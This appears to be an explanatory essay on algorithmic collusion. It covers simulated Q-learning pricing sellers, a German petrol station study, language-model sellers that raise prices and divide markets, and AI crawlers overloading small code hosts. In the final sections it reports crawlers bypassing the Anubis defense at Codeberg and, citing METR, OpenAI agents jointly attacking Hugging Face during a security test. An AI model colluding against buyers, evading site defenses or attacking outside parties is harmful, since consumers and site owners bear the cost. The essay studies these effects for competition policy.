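The selfish agents in Harvest and Cleanup stopped using their punishment beam, but a price cut is less of a sacrifice for the punisher. In the table, a seller whose rival has undercut it earns 22.3 by cutting its price too and only 11.8 by keeping it high. The two sellers also meet in every period, so the one that punishes benefits from any restraint its rival later shows.

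### Whether the sellers really punish each other

A price war followed by a recovery could have another cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same simulated market and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a forced price cut. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price rise, even though a colluding seller has little reason to discourage price rises. In nine out of ten pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same price cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs with random strategies returned to their old prices in 70% of trials.

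Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each program with a seller that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the seller despite this real threat.

After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues considered this hard to explain if the prices were merely drifting back to a resting point. It is fair evidence that the programs had learned some kind of price war, but it doesn't explain why price rises set off the same reaction.

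Whether a threat works depends on which deviation it has to deter. In 92% of the new pairs, a seller lost by undercutting once and then returning to its old strategy. But a seller that knew its rival's whole strategy could have planned a series of prices that raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of 0.2% from failing to play the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering only single price changes. If they are right, the sellers' threats deter a simple undercut but not a well-planned series of prices, and prices stay high because neither program tries the more profitable series.

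*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that prices can also stay high without punishment in a model of Q-learning sellers. It describes earlier work in which sellers that learned only from the prices they had charged could stay close to the monopoly price, while sellers that also worked out what other prices would have earned became competitive. In that work, better learning made cooperation collapse, as it does in the one-shot helping game. The cause of high prices matters for the claim that mixed motives call for additional skills, because a program that keeps its price high only because it overlooked a chance to profit by undercutting hasn't learned to make threats.

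Other learning methods give somewhat better evidence of punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used programs that could charge any price, not just one of 15. In 36% of the simulations, learned punishments made it unprofitable to undercut for one period. In the rest, undercutting was profitable but typically gained only hundredths of a percent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also reports high prices that fit a pattern of reward and punishment.

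Frick's results also weaken the objection that programs learn to collude too slowly to matter. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Frick's programs could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, or just under six months.

Owners could train their programs in simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival is of little use with another. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained sellers, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before re-matching, and average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices, which benefits buyers. LOLA agents from separate training runs similarly lost their gains from cooperation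 in the game Bach or Stravinsky.

### Petrol stations in Germany

According to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices by 2015. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Field data avoid this objection because they show the effect of whatever software sellers use.

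German petrol stations must report every price change in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available there in 2017, but stations don't disclose whether they use it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They found the week of the clearest change in each measure, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

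Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted software to predict whether each station would adopt it. A brand may help its stations pay for software, and its policy shouldn't depend on conditions at any single station.

In areas with two stations, average margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) didn't change if only one station adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, and prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of 50 litres. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change.

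This is good evidence that the software affected competition. If it had only predicted demand or wholesale prices better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which fits gradual learning. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to react to a price rise. In this respect they resembled sellers that punish undercutting more closely than the simulated pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.

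The size of the effect is less certain, because it changed with how the researchers identified adopters and estimated margins. The table compares an early draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) with the 2021 draft and the accepted version, which two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised for competition lawyers in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all rivals adopted |
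|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | about 30% | 12% | nearly 30% |
| 2021 draft | about 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted version | about 20% | 15% | almost 40% |

The last column covers areas with two stations in the drafts, and areas with two or three in the accepted version. A webinar summary from MSI (2024), a marketing research organisation, gives 30% for the same kind of area. The journal version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) has the same main pattern, in which margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

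Assad and colleagues inferred adoption partly from how quickly stations responded to rivals, so adopters would be expected to respond quickly. This way of identifying adopters doesn't explain why they matched price cuts but not rises. Simple price matching might also be enough to raise margins. If a station knows that its rival will match any cut within minutes, it has little to gain by cutting, whether or not either program has learned anything about the other.

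Competing stations may use the same pricing program. The 2020 draft describes Pricecast Fuel, which the Danish company a2i Systems offered to several brands in Germany. A supplier that collects data from competing stations could coordinate their prices, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out which stations use which software. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand.

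Outsiders also can't tell what goal each program has been given. According to the 2020 draft, owners can set goals such as keeping their market share, or add limits such as a minimum price. If two owners each set a minimum price, their margins could rise even if their programs haven't learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues could calculate the profit from every possible undercut, but nobody can do this for the petrol stations without knowing their customers, their costs and the instructions given to their programs.

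### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without first training in a market for years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) identifies long training and possible exploitation by competitors as two practical obstacles for earlier pricing programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected those prices. Concern about price wars contributed to these results. Language models may therefore avoid undercutting competitors because they expect retaliation, even if they have never experienced it in that market.

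Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market, as the models in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did when they decided how much of several products to sell. Suppose two sellers offer two products, each with a price of 10 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If they compete in both, each sells 3.33 units of each product at a price of 3.33 and earns 22.2 in total. If each sells only one product, it sells 5 units at a price of 5 and earns 25. Buyers then pay 50% more per unit and get 5 units of each product instead of 6.67. If one product were more profitable, the sellers would also have to agree on who sells it, as the friends in Bach or Stravinsky have to agree on a concert.

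In the shared-stock experiment by Downes and colleagues, language models tended to take less than they could have. Between competing sellers, the same restraint keeps prices high. Making models more cooperative in general could therefore help people who share a fishery but hurt a shop's customers.

The law mostly targets agreements between sellers. *Learning to Charge More* explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the pricing cases in US courts up to then rested on agreements. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and programmed their software to apply the agreement. Clark and Ershov describe more than 20 lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents. The plaintiffs claimed that property owners had used the software to coordinate. These cases involve either agreements between people or the use of shared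 software, so they aren't evidence that separate programs have learned to collude.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated market. The later results show that if investigators only forced a price cut and watched for a price war, they might mistake a general reaction to disturbance for a threat, and they would miss high prices that involve no punishment. They would learn more if they also forced a price rise, tried the program with unfamiliar rivals, and calculated the most profitable way to undercut it.

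### Crawlers on small websites

Some companies collect training data for AI with crawlers, programs that copy pages from the web. Crawlers can overload small sites that host source code, because many such sites build a page anew for each request. In the blog post *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes giving up a private code server rather than spend spare time fighting crawlers. The code is now on GitLab and GitHub, two large hosts. The blog uses stored pages, which take little work to deliver, but crawlers have caused an outage there too. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, a short news summary, reports that crawlers got past a tool meant to stop them at Codeberg, a community site for sharing code, and made the site very slow.

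A shared site can become a commons that crawlers overuse. Suppose ten companies crawl the same site. One more visit is worth 1 to the company that makes it, but slows the site enough to reduce every company's benefit, including its own, by 0.2. That company makes a net gain of 0.8, even though the ten companies together make a net loss of 1. If they all keep adding visits, the site may close, much as a patch of apples in Harvest never recovers once an agent has taken the last one.

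However, the companies may lose little when a small site closes, especially if they have already copied the code or can find it on GitHub. Most of the harm then falls on the site's owner and users. Even crawlers that cooperated perfectly with each other might overload the site, because the owner and users have no part in the arrangement. They are more like the buyers in the pricing game than like a neighbour who gets no help. The reports also don't show that the crawlers learn from each other's behaviour. The crawlers may only be following fixed instructions to download as much as they can.

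Agents can also cooperate against an outsider more directly. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

People investigate damage of this kind and complain about overloaded sites, but they rarely report a crawler that waits between requests. Published incidents therefore overrepresent failures to cooperate on shared networks, and we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high may instead be underreported, because the sellers who use them have a strong reason to stay quiet and customers may never learn what a competitive price would have been.
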